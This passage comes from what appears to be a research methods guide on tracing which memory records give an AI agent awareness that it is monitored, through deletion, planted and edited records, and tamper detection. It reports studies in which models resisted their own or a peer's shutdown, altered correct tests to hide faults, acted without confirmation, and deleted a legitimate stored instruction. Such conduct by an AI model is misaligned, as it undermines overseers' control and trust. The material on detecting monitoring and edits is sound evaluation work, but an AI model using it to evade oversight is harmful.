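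Rebuilding matters because a weekly summary usually covers more than one event. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) warns that deleting a derived record can destroy content that came from other sources. If R2 also mentioned the full disk from R7, deleting R2 would remove that mention too. Rebuilding R2 from the rest of the week's records gives something close to the summary the agent would have written if the reviewer had never quoted its command. The new wording will also differ from the old in ways unrelated to R1, so the comparison version should have an R2 freshly written from all the week's records, including R1.

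The links have to be nearly complete. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a system that withdraws a deleted item's descendants from use and then republishes repaired versions. When every link was recorded, none of the affected items stayed in use. When the researchers dropped 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and when they dropped 5%, 61.8% did. The effect is probably this large because one missing link can hide everything further down the chain.

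One record can derive from another without any recorded link between them. *MemTX* (2026), which describes another system of this type, acknowledges that its system never repairs a derivation that nobody wrote down. After reading R1, the maintenance agent might start adding "all commands reported in full" to its notes. Those notes don't mention R1 or any reviewer, but a later session might guess from them that somebody checks. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) gives a similar example from a chat. After the messages that match a user's location are deleted, the location can still be worked out from later replies.

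Deleted text may also survive outside the records the agent normally reads. *Forget the Lineage* reports that version 2.2.1 of Mem0 writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. An agent that can run commands on the same machine might be able to read that table, so the experimenter should delete the text there too.

### Whether agents repair derived records themselves

The evidence suggests that after R1 is gone, most current systems won't correct R2. Zhao and colleagues tested six memory systems and found that after a deletion, these still had between 69.8% and 89.6% of the affected items in use. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how reliably changes are passed on to derived records as an open question.

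Memory systems often fail to detect that an old record needs changing. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies new information that undermines an old memory without contradicting it, such as news that a user who cycles to work has broken a leg. Given such information, the memory system LightMem found the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases, but classified only 3.3% of the entries it found as needing an update.

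Even a system that detects the change may write the wrong replacement. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured detection and rewriting separately, using values that depend on a person's own definition, such as their "important contacts". After the definition changed, a memory system that never detected the change gave the right value for 7.5% of the affected items. One that detected nearly every change and had a model recompute the value was right for 6.7%. None of the four open-weight models tested rewrote more than a quarter of these values correctly, while exact recalculation got at least 91% right.

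These values require counting over many records, so rewriting a short summary like R2 should be easier. A Claude model that could see all the relevant records also came close to exact recalculation. Still, Xu and colleagues' results are a reason to read every rebuilt record rather than assume it is correct.

Telling the agent to forget R1 would be a poor substitute for removing it. Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems on 135 requests to forget something, and no system fully satisfied more than 1.5% of them. The simplest system stored each request like any other message, so a request to forget that people review the agent's commands would add another record about reviewers.

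Some memory systems keep a record after marking it as out of date. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement. None enforced the change in every case. Two returned both policies and ranked the old one above the new one, though one of these did so only after the researchers overrode its default filter. Agents using these two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The experimenter therefore needs to check the saved prompts for R1 even after the system reports that the record is no longer valid.

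Full removal works when the experimenter's own program carries it out. In *When Evidence Changes*, Chu (2026) had two small models draw up medication lists from hospital records after one document turned out to belong to another patient. The program removed that document and everything derived from it, and the models never listed its drug in 288 attempts. Recomputing only the affected records gave the same result as rebuilding the whole memory and used between a tenth and a fifth as many tokens. Chu did not test the models with the derived records left in place, so the study doesn't show how often they would have listed the drug in that case.

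### Credit, causes and the smallest sets

Shapley values divide credit fairly among records, but they don't give a causal account. For example, R1's Shapley value is 0.4, yet no single deletion lowers the agent's score by 0.4. Removing R1 lowers the score by 0.0 if R2 is present and by 0.8 if it isn't. The Shapley value averages these two effects, with weights set by a fairness rule rather than by how the agent works.

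Each term in the average is the result of a real intervention, so the Shapley value is a causal effect averaged over many possible stores. But the choice of stores needs a justification, because a deployed agent that always has both R1 and R2 is never in the situation where R1 adds 0.8. Lu and colleagues argue more generally that attribution scores depend on the intervention, on how the method weights combinations and on what it measures, so there is no universal score of importance.

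The difficulty is worse when one record was written from another. The agent wrote R2 from R1, so only a deletion can produce a combination that has R2 without R1. If the reviewer had never quoted the command, neither record would exist and the score would be 0.1, whereas if only the agent's summary were missing, R1 would have kept the score at 0.9. An account of how the agent came to know about monitoring should therefore credit R1 with all 0.8 and R2 with none. The Shapley value gives them equal credit because it doesn't depend on which record came first.

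Shapley values are still useful for screening. They pick out R1 and R2, which leave-one-out misses, and in the case where a summary repeats R3, they pick out all three records. But a value near zero doesn't prove that a record is irrelevant, because the effects of a record that helps in some combinations and misleads in others could average out to zero.

For the final report, it is more informative to list the sets of records that matter. Zhang and colleagues define a sufficient set as a smallest combination of evidence that implies a fact, with nothing in it to spare. They define a cut as a set that contains at least one record from every sufficient set, so that deleting it leaves no combination intact. For the maintenance agent, with R2 counted as evidence in the same way as R1, the sets are short:

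| Item of knowledge | Sufficient sets | Smallest cuts | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review the agent's commands | R1 alone; R2 alone | R1 and R2 together | The agent wrote R2 from R1 |
| Audits fall on Tuesdays at 02:00 | R3 and R4 together | R3 alone; R4 alone | None |

Each entry describes a repeatable experiment. The sufficient sets predict the result of adding records to an empty store, and the cuts predict the result of removing records from the full one. The two items have identical Shapley values, but the sufficient sets of each are the cuts of the other.

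Finding the sets can take many tests in a larger store. Zhang and colleagues gave each secret eight turns of evidence, which formed about 16 sufficient sets on average. The smallest cut contained three turns on average and five at most, so testing only pairs would have missed most of these cuts. Putting records back one at a time always ends with a cut if no record makes the agent know less, but that cut may not be the smallest and can depend on the order. For example, whichever of R3 and R4 is tried first goes back into the store, and the other stays out. Repeating the procedure in several different orders should find more of the cuts.

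The experimenter also has to decide in advance what counts as erased. The secrets in *MemCut* were all-or-nothing by design, but the maintenance agent might still score 0.3 after a deletion because a vague note hints at reviewers. If the baseline is 0.1 and the rule requires a score of 0.2 or below, the search would reject that set of deletions and continue until it found the note.

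## Adding fabricated records and editing real ones

Removing a record from a full store tests whether the record is necessary for the agent to know a fact, and adding it to an empty store tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests give opposite results for the maintenance agent's entangled records.

| Record | Item of knowledge | Enough by itself? | Needed in the full store? |
|---|---|---|---|
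| R1 | People review the agent's commands | Yes | No |
| R2 | People review the agent's commands | Yes | No |
| R3 | The audit time | No | Yes |
| R4 | The audit time | No | Yes |
| R6 | The host name, when the agent cannot run commands | Yes | Yes |
| R7 | Any of these | No | No |

Researchers who study the inside of language models face the same difficulty when they use activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activity from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying activity from an intact run into a corrupted one shows which parts are enough to restore a behaviour, while copying in the other direction shows which parts the behaviour needs. Only the first method finds both parts when either one is enough, as with R1 and R2, and only the second finds both when the behaviour needs them both,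 as with R3 and R4.

Neither result implies the other. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of a network, that the two effects depend on different quantities and that neither sets a limit on the other without further assumptions.

Adding records also lets the experimenter test information that isn't in the agent's real history. A fabricated record can contain exactly one clue, or a false date that the agent could not have learned anywhere else. But adding a record shows only that the agent could learn from it, not how the agent learned in deployment. Suppose an invented email about logging software raises the agent's score from 0.1 to 0.9. If the deployed agent never received such an email, it must have learned about monitoring in some other way. Even adding a copy of a real record shows only that the record could have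 been the source. To attribute the knowledge to R1, the experimenter also has to show that R1 reaches the prompt in ordinary use, and that removing it together with its substitutes lowers the score.

### Changing one fact at a time

R1 indicates that a reviewer exists, takes an interest in the agent's work, and has seen a command that the agent never reported. Adding R1 to an empty store measures the combined effect of these three pieces of information. To separate their effects, the experimenter can write pairs of records that differ in only one of them.

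Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this kind of replacement over blanking something out. Their example is a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Blanking out some of the model's activity could interfere with how it processes the landmark, the language or the grammar. Replacing that activity with activity from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while using an Italian version of the original sentence changes only the language. Different edits to R1 would likewise test different things. Changing the reviewer to an automated script tests whether the agent distinguishes people from software. Changing the quoted command to one that another agent ran tests whether the agent applies the lesson to itself.

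The most informative edit to R1 changes whether the agent had reported the command. This is hard to change alone, because having the reviewer quote a different command also changes the wording. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) solves a similar problem in a study of models that compare two responses with labels, such as a description of the author. Each pair of responses appears twice, with the labels swapped the second time and the wording, punctuation and capital letters unchanged. Any preference for one response therefore affects both labels equally.

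For the maintenance agent, suppose that it restarts a web server and clears a cache, but mentions only one of these in its report. A reviewer then quotes one of the two commands. That gives four versions of the episode, here with invented scores on whether people review the agent's commands:

| The agent reports | The reviewer quotes | Had the agent reported it? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The restart | The restart | Yes | 0.28 |
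| The cache | The cache | Yes | 0.32 |
| The restart | The cache | No | 0.88 |
| The cache | The restart | No | 0.92 |

The baseline with an empty store is 0.1. The average is 0.3 when the reviewer quotes a command the agent had reported, and 0.9 when the reviewer quotes one it had not. Each command appears equally often in the report and in the quotation, so neither command can explain the difference between these averages. Of the 0.8 that the episode with the unreported command adds to the baseline, 0.2 comes from the reviewer quoting any command at all, and 0.6 comes from the agent not having reported it.

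A difference within a matched pair needs a baseline, because harmless rewording also changes models' outputs. Tests for social bias, for example, often use two prompts that differ only in a demographic detail and attribute any difference in the output to that detail. *Compared to What?* (2026) instead uses paraphrases as a baseline. A sham edit to R1 provides this baseline here. If rewording the episode moves the score by 0.1, a gap of 0.12 between the two versions of a matched pair is little evidence that the detail that differs between them had an effect.

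### Planting a false value in a real record

Editing a real record can show where an answer comes from without lowering the agent's score. According to R3, jobs pause every Tuesday at 02:00. The experimenter changes Tuesday to Thursday in a copy of the store, leaves R4 alone and asks the agent when audits happen. An agent that answers "Thursday" either used the edited record or guessed.

Choosing the day at random addresses the guessing. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) takes a similar precaution in experiments that add a cue, such as a professor's stated opinion, to an exam question.

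 The cue points to an option picked at random, which may be the correct one, and the model answers ten times with the cue and ten times without it. Agreement with a cue proves little by itself, since the model might have given that answer anyway. For the audit day, let $p_d$ be the probability that an agent that ignores R3 would answer day $d$. If each of the seven days is equally likely to be the planted one, the probability of a match is

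$$\sum_d p_d \times \tfrac{1}{7} = \tfrac{1}{7}$$

The probabilities $p_d$ add up to 1, so the agent's preference for a particular day doesn't change the 14% chance rate. An agent that names the planted day in 90% of runs is clearly using R3.

Answers other than the planted day are useful too. If the agent names the planted day in 60% of runs and Tuesday in another 30%, some other record probably still lists Tuesday. Deleting R3 would also reveal another source, but not how the agent chooses between the two. The experimenter should run these tests on copies with simulated servers, because an agent with a false maintenance schedule could cause real damage.

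### What to compare an added record with

Some of the rise after adding a record may come from having any record at all, whatever it contains. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of shortened prompts, used a control for this. Deleting sentences from a passage made the model gpt-6-luna get some questions wrong that it had answered correctly from the full text. The researchers then put back either some of the deleted evidence or the same number of sentences that were not evidence for any question. Putting back evidence corrected a larger share of the errors than putting back the other sentences, by 26.8 percentage points. Both figures include any benefit from the extra text alone, so the difference between them is the effect of the evidence.

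Yao and colleagues also compared texts that contained the evidence for a claim with texts of the same number of sentences that did not. With the evidence, accuracy was 50.0 points higher on FEVER, a set of factual claims, but only 17.8 points higher on a set of claims about clinical trials.

A replacement record sometimes has to match the original in vocabulary as well as length, and vocabulary is harder to control. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) checks whether superficial features reveal which passages can answer a question. Replacing a needed passage with a distractor keeps the number of passages constant, so counting them does no better than chance. But counting how many of the question's words appeared in the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993. The score fell to 0.573 when people had written the unanswerable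 questions about the same passage.

A note about a stuck print queue is therefore a weak control for R1, because the two share almost no words. A better control would be a message in which a reviewer asks the agent how to run a command. It mentions reviewers and commands but does not show that anyone sees what the agent runs. If the score rises as much with this message as with R1, the agent is reacting to the vocabulary.

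An agent can also reach the right answer without good grounds. On FEVER, one method of choosing which sentences to keep led the model to the correct label 25.2 points more often than random deletion did. The advantage disappeared when Yao and colleagues scored the answers against what the remaining text supported, counting "not enough info" as correct if all the evidence was gone. The same problem arises when the reviewer quotes a command that the maintenance agent had reported. If the agent answers that people review its commands, it is right, but the record does not establish this. The experimenter should count such answers separately from answers the records support.

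### Checking that the memory caused the difference

When the probe is an open-ended task, someone has to judge whether two answers differ because of the memory or by chance. *ConMem* compares answers produced with and without one memory on a relevant, an irrelevant and a risky question. A judge model picks the better answer without seeing the memory or knowing which answer was produced with it. A separate auditor sees the memory and decides whether it changed the answer.

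The researchers tested the method on 1,079 candidate memories that users had marked as worth keeping or not. It agreed with the users in 75.16% of cases. Agreement fell to 72.57% without the blind judge and to 55.05% without the auditor. The auditor probably matters so much because two answers from the same model often differ in quality for reasons unrelated to the memory.

*ConMem* did only slightly better overall than a program that kept every memory would have, because users wanted to keep 72.2% of them. It rejected only 39.33% of the unwanted memories, and only 12.90% of those that were unwanted because they were applied in the wrong context. Its comparison is a good model for an experiment, but its automatic verdicts need checking by hand.

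The prompt with the memory also included an instruction to use the memory only where relevant, so the two prompts differed by more than the memory. A better design would include the instruction in both prompts and put a routine record in the control.

### From a hint to a plain statement

Researchers can add a single fabricated record to test whether a particular clue triggers the agent's situational awareness, then try a series of records with progressively stronger clues to find how strong a clue the agent needs. The scores below are invented and assume that each record is the only one in the store.

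| Strength | Record | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent clears a full disk | 0.10 |
| Faint hint | A reviewer thanks the agent for a quick repair | 0.15 |
| Hint | A reviewer quotes a command that the agent reported | 0.30 |
| Strong evidence | A reviewer quotes a command that the agent did not report | 0.90 |
| Plain statement | A note says that people review the agent's commands | 0.90 |

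The plain statement has no more effect than the strong evidence, so this agent can draw the conclusion itself. A weaker model might score 0.3 on the strong evidence and 0.9 on the plain statement, which would mean that it can repeat the conclusion but not infer it from evidence. The experimenter can also use the results to search a large real store, looking first for records at least as revealing as the weakest one that worked.

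The plain statement is also a check on the experiment. If even that does not raise the score, the record may not have reached the prompt, or the probe question may be faulty. A model can also have the evidence and still answer incorrectly. *CoverSynth* (2026), which builds tests for search systems, reports that a model given only the correct evidence answered just 61% of one set of human-written questions correctly.

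In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a series of five graded levels, though they varied the question and kept the memory fixed. They studied cases where past examples teach a model a habit that does not fit a new problem. In one template, every remembered problem asks how many minutes a traveller has left on arrival, which requires subtraction. The new question asks how long the journey takes, which requires only addition. The lowest level uses natural wording. Higher levels add phrases that recall the old problems, such as "after using up the travel time", without changing the correct answer.

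The researchers used these questions to test a method that predicts, before the model answers, whether its memory will mislead it. The method measures how the model's internal activity shifts between the remembered questions and the new one. In six tests on mathematics, programming and reasoning problems, its AUROC ranged from 0.716 to 0.861 and was higher than that of all eight alternatives every time. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The method needs access to their internal activity, which most users of commercial models don't have.

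In one pair of programming questions with the same misleading phrase, the model ignored its memory in one answer and followed it in the other. Its confidence was nearly the same in both (0.964 and 0.959), so an experimenter planting records could not have used confidence to tell whether the memory had any effect.

The number of records also matters. In one template, every problem in memory involved doubling a total, while the new question asked for the total without doubling. The model correctly answered 50 with one to eight examples in memory, but answered 100 with twelve or more. Similarly, one faint hint about reviewers may not affect the maintenance agent even if a dozen would.

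Strength can therefore mean how much a record implies, how prominently it is worded, or how many records there are. Tran and colleagues' levels change the prominence, while the table above changes what the record implies. An experimenter who increased both at once would not know which had raised the score.

### Planted histories that changed what models did

The experiments so far mostly measure models' answers. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* gives evidence that an invented history can also change a model's actions. In its scenarios, a model at a fictional company had to assess another AI agent or look after that agent's files. Doing the job properly would lead to the other agent being shut down. The model had no instructions to prevent this.

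The researchers varied what the model could learn about its past work with the other agent. The history gave a trust score of 9.5 out of ten for a cooperative partner, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one. They also varied how the history reached the model. In one condition, the model came across it in a company file during the task. In another, the system prompt mentioned the relationship as well. In the third, the model learned of it only from a memory summary retrieved before starting.

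All eight models sometimes protected the other agent at the expense of the task, and they did so more when the history was good. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that the rate for Gemini 3 Flash reached 99.7% in one scenario with a trusted partner. The models also protected partners with a bad history, so some of this behaviour did not depend on trust, and the effect of the planted history is only the difference in rates between trust levels.

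Another comparison is more relevant to situational awareness because it concerns a simple fact about the model's circumstances, whether another agent is present. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro resisted its own shutdown in 31% of runs when it knew another agent was present, and in 1% when there was none. The study measured the model's behaviour, but not what the model had concluded from the history.

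Other researchers repeated part of the study with five of the models, using 50 runs per condition. In most scenarios the effect went in the same direction, but it was not always the same size. Their rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team then reran Gemini 3 Flash with its own unchanged code and also got different results, so the hosted model may have changed. This is another reason to rerun the baseline alongside each experiment.

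The replication also included a matched comparison that kept the history the same but replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job. The rates did not differ significantly in the four models tested, which counts against the idea that the models were showing special loyalty to other AIs.

A planted memory can seem weak simply because the model didn't read it. Qwen3.5-2B, the smallest model in the replication, read the memory summary in only about 46% of runs. Adding a one-sentence reminder raised this to 99%.

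Other parts of the prompt can also cause behaviour that seems to come from a record. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research on earlier reports of models resisting shutdown, which found that the behaviour came largely from prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve the goal. It almost disappeared without that wording. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation study, told Kahn that its prompts contained no such language.

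### The same episode as a transcript or a note

Two records of one event can have very different effects. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had models carry out minor chores, such as deleting benchmark results. When the model asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother. The model then wrote a note for future sessions. In one note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

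The researchers then gave fresh copies of the model a more serious task, in which it ought to check with the user first. Some copies received the note, some received the raw transcript of the same chore, and some had no memory. The note and the transcript arrived in the same place in the prompt, under the same heading. In 100 everyday scenarios, the models acted without checking at these rates:

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Note |
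|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, Liang and colleagues also sorted the scenarios by type, such as finance or housing. Transcripts led to fewer unsafe actions than notes in 57 of the 58 comparisons and tied in the other. However, the two forms had about the same effect on Opus 4.8. The same was true of Sonnet 4.6, at roughly 83%, in tasks where it applied a batch of decisions that somebody had already reviewed.

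Part of the explanation is that the notes left out the circumstances. A transcript shows that the user waived confirmation for one deletion, but the note turns this into a general rule. A judge model rated 93.0% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. Breadth does not explain everything, though, because notes the judge rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions in 79.1% of cases, compared with 86.0% for the broadest. Transcripts are also longer than notes, and the researchers have not ruled out length as a factor.

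The gap was even larger in a software test. After ten sessions of correcting outdated tests, Sonnet 5 altered correct tests in ways that hid real faults. It did this in 82.3% of runs with its own notes, 0.8% with transcripts of the same sessions and 3.2% with no memory. Someone who had planted only the transcripts would have concluded that the experience was harmless.

The wording of a record is therefore part of the treatment. R1 contains the evidence about monitoring and R2 states the conclusion, much as a transcript differs from a note. Liang and colleagues measured unsafe actions rather than situational awareness, almost entirely in one family of models, so the gap may be a different size for situational awareness or in other models. Still, an experimenter could easily underestimate what the agent learns from such an event by pasting a transcript into a store that normally holds short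 notes, or could overestimate it by writing an unusually blunt note.

Their procedure suggests a way to avoid both errors. The experimenter can script the episode, run a copy of the agent through it, and have the copy write the note with its usual memory tool. The note will then resemble the agent's other records in style and detail, which may also make the agent less likely to reject it as someone else's. Notes about the same event vary, so the experimenter needs more than one. Liang and colleagues ran 120 of these sessions per model, combining 20 chores with six ways of telling the model not to ask.

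## Agents that notice altered records

An agent that notices an edited record can learn from the edit itself. Suppose the maintenance agent can tell that somebody has rewritten R7, the record about a full disk. It can conclude that somebody reads and changes its memory, and may then answer that people monitor its work. Neither version of R7 mentions monitoring, so the experiment would have created the knowledge whose source the experimenter wanted to find.

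This problem is worst for questions about oversight, because an agent that notices an edit has direct evidence that people inspect it. It learns almost nothing about its host name or model version from the edit.

### Noticing, resisting and saying so

An agent can respond to an altered record in three ways. If it notices the edit, its oversight score may rise whatever the record contains. If it resists the content and answers as it would have without the record, the record looks less informative than it is. If it says that somebody has tampered with the record, the experimenter at least knows that it noticed the edit.

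These responses often occur separately. In one of Tran and colleagues' case studies, a model had learned from its memories to double the total whenever a problem mentioned Tuesday. Given a new problem, the model worked out that the correct answer was 61 but still doubled it and answered 122. The memory was misleading, not tampered with, but the case shows a model can recognise an error and follow it anyway.

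The best evidence on tampering comes from studies that alter a model's replies or reasoning within a conversation. Few studies have altered stored records, and none of those described here measured whether noticing an edit makes an agent more aware of its oversight. The claim that it does is an inference, though it goes only slightly beyond the evidence.

### The study of prefill awareness

A prefill is text that a researcher places in a model's turn so that the model continues as if it had written the text itself. Safety researchers use prefills to put models in situations that rarely arise naturally. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell prefills from their own text.

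A model might object to a harmful prefill simply because it is harmful. To avoid this, the researchers used trivial preferences, such as indie games or blockbuster games. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions, and 1,527 were left after the researchers removed near-duplicates. They put each question to each model in seven wordings and kept only those that the model answered the same way every time. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 such questions. Since they knew which option the model preferred, they could insert text in favour of the other one. They did this in three ways:

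- **Thinking tampering**: the model continues an unfinished piece of reasoning that leans towards the other option.
- **Direct-answer tampering**: the model continues an answer whose first 25 or so words already favour the other option.
- **Past-round tampering**: the conversation contains a complete earlier reply that chooses the other option, and the user then asks for a final answer.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether all of its earlier text was its own, and it had to answer "me" or "not me". This measured detection. To measure resistance, a judge model checked whether the final choice went against the inserted text. The results for Opus 4.5 were:

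| Type of tampering | Detected | Detected, but followed the text | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Direct answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Past round | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never answered "not me" about untampered replies. Detection accuracy was only weakly correlated with resistance (0.08) across all eight models, types of tampering and directions of argument.

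Detection and resistance seem to depend on different cues. When the researchers had other models rephrase the inserted text without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it were 4.7 times as high, but resistance was essentially unchanged. When the text argued against the model's preference rather than for it, the odds of resistance were 32 times as high and the odds of detection only 1.7 times as high. Style had a strong effect on detection in all three Claude models but none in Gemini 3 Flash. If the same holds for records, a Claude agent would notice an edit mostly because of its wording and accept or reject it mostly because of its content.

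Opus 4.5 detected fewer insertions when the question did not mention prefill attacks. When it could reason before answering, it detected tampering with its thinking about 95% of the time. The percentages in the table are therefore closer to a lower bound on the model's ability than a measure of it.

In a separate test, 14 models were asked only to continue conversations in which the researchers had replaced one reply. Fewer than 1% of any model's continuations mentioned tampering. But when Opus 4.6 was asked to rate how likely it was that a reply had been altered, it ranked replaced replies above original ones about 80% of the time. An experimenter therefore can't infer that an agent noticed nothing from its failure to mention tampering.

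False alarms did occur with longer transcripts of agents at work. On software tasks, Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost every time, even about most of its own successful attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake, claiming a successful attempt by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its own and saying that it remembered the whole thinking process. An agent may be just as unreliable about its memory store, so the experimenter also needs to ask it about unedited stores.

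Some models detected foreign text from a clue the researchers had not intended. When their evaluation software reloaded saved messages from GPT-5.2, it added hidden tags containing an encoded message identifier. The software's transcript viewer did not show the tags, but the tested models received them. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it had not written the messages. The tags changed its attribution rate by 24 percentage points on chat transcripts, and by 8.5 points in the opposite direction on software tasks. An experimenter who edits an agent's records should check the raw text that reaches the model, because a memory viewer may hide similar tags.

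Wang and colleagues altered turns in a conversation, not stored records, and this difference probably affects detection. A prefill appears in the prompt as something the model has just said, while a record usually appears as the contents of a file that the agent may not have written. For example, R1 contains a reviewer's words, so a style unlike the agent's own would not be suspicious there.

### Registering a change without recognising its cause

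Even a model that reacts to an alteration may not detect that somebody made it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", while the model was still writing. Nineteen open models each went through 10,100 trials, and all became less certain of their next words after a replacement. The models remarked that a word was out of place in 1% to 46% of their answers, depending on the model, but stated that one word had replaced another in fewer than 0.1% of answers overall.

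When the models did comment, they usually gave an innocent explanation, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had been trying to be playful. The size of a model's internal reaction did not reliably predict whether it would comment. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise in surprise but remarked on the odd word in only 13% of its answers, while Qwen2.5-14B did so in 46% after a rise one-third the size.

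These innocent explanations matter for memory experiments because an edit contaminates the experiment only if the agent concludes that somebody else changed the record. If the maintenance agent takes an odd phrase in R7 for its own typo, it learns nothing about oversight. Cetoli's replacements were far cruder than a careful edit and derailed most of the answers, so the rates would probably be different for memory records.

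Insertions seem easier to detect than deletions or paraphrases. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, edited the written reasoning of four open models. The models did no better than chance at telling edited reasoning from unedited, and generally only modestly better than chance when warned that their reasoning might have been edited.

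The researchers then told the models that one step had changed, and how, and asked which step it was. On one set of exam questions, the models identified an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but a deleted or paraphrased step in only a few per cent. They were no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's. For edits meant to go unnoticed, this favours deletion and light rewording over adding sentences. But Napa and colleagues could not test the leading proprietary models, because their providers don't allow this kind of insertion, and they suspect that those models would do better.

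Models can also answer very differently depending on what they are asked about tampering. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, made ten open models begin their answers to harmful requests with compliant text, then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Where the inserted text had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had intended an average of 25.3% of the resulting answers.

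Qwen3-14B claimed only 12.7% of the inserted answers, so it seemed fairly good at recognising them. But when the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with its response, it almost always said no, whether or not they had inserted anything. An experimenter who asked only about tampering would conclude that the model doesn't notice insertions.

The models also seemed to judge whether they would normally refuse the request, rather than recognise their own writing. When the researchers altered six models' weights to suppress refusal, the models claimed manipulated answers as their own almost as often as they claimed natural ones. A model has no such clue when someone edits its note about server maintenance, because it would not refuse to write either version.

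### Why an earlier session is harder to check

A model can also compare text with what it had intended to write. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) showed this with Llama-3.1-70B in *From Simulation to Enaction*. In one test, the user asks the model to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and the researchers make the reply begin with "Haggis is". When asked afterwards, the model correctly reports that somebody prefilled its answer.

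The researchers then changed what the model had apparently intended to say. As a model reads a prompt, it stores internal activity for each word and uses it later. They replaced the activity for the user's message with activity from a prompt that asked for a description of haggis. The visible text stayed the same, but the model now answered that nobody had prefilled its answer. Across five topics, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict had been between 0.56 and 0.99. It fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

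The reverse also worked. When the model had chosen a food freely and the researchers replaced its activity with activity from the haggis prompt, it wrongly reported a prefill. They produced this error in all eight topics they tried, although the point where the replacement had to begin varied by topic.

The agent probably can't make this comparison for a record from an earlier session. When the maintenance agent wrote R2, its internal activity may have reflected what it intended to say about R1. The program discards that activity when the session ends and saves only the text. A week later, the model reads R2 in a new prompt and computes new activity from that prompt, so the agent can't check an edited R2 against what it originally meant to write.

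Another signal could remain, because it depends only on the text. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that larger models were more certain of the next word when reading their own writing than another model's, even when the text was outside the model's own turn, as a retrieved record usually is. A record in an unfamiliar style might therefore still affect the agent. But Llama did not use its internal representation of surprise when it reported prefills, so it is unclear whether an agent could use this signal to identify an edit.

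The experiments used short, simple prompts and did not include agents. An agent's prompt mixes the agent's own writing with files, tool output and messages from people, which could weaken either signal.

### Two direct tests on memory

Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, corrupted an agent's saved entries at different points in attempts that had otherwise succeeded. The entries hold the agent's plan and the facts it has verified while researching a question. The agent can also clear its conversation, after which it sees only its instructions, the question and the saved entries.

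When the plan was altered just after the agent had written it, the agent followed the new plan without objection. It had not yet gathered any evidence that could contradict the change. When a verified fact was altered several steps after the agent had established it, the agent often spotted the inconsistency, because the original search results were still in the conversation. When the altered fact was one the agent had saved before clearing the conversation, the agent never recovered.

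This was a qualitative study, so it gives no percentage for "often". The result after clearing is the most relevant to stored memories, because a new session also starts without the conversation that produced those memories. This result suggests that an agent will usually accept a plausible edit to an old record.

An agent may be able to detect such changes if it has another source of evidence, although Zhu and colleagues call them undetectable in principle. If the experimenter changes Tuesday to Thursday in R3, the maintenance agent could look at the server's schedule and find that jobs still pause on Tuesdays. The researchers also suggest storing a link to the evidence with each fact so that the agent can recheck it later. This would make agents more reliable and edits harder to hide. Even then, an agent that finds a wrong fact may assume that it made the mistake itself.

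An agent can also suspect tampering where there was none. Letta, a company that makes software for agents with long-term memory, describes a case from its tests of whether agents follow stored instructions. Claude Sonnet 5 found a legitimate but unexplained standing instruction in its memory and judged it to be "exactly the shape of a prompt injection" (a malicious instruction hidden in text that an agent reads), so it deleted the instruction instead of following it.

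Letta describes only this one case and gives no rate. A fabricated record that gives a rule without a reason may make an agent suspicious, so it is safer to include some context. The agent may also delete the record that the experimenter is studying. The experimenter can prevent this by switching off writing to the copied store, but the agent may still become suspicious.

### Making an edit harder to notice

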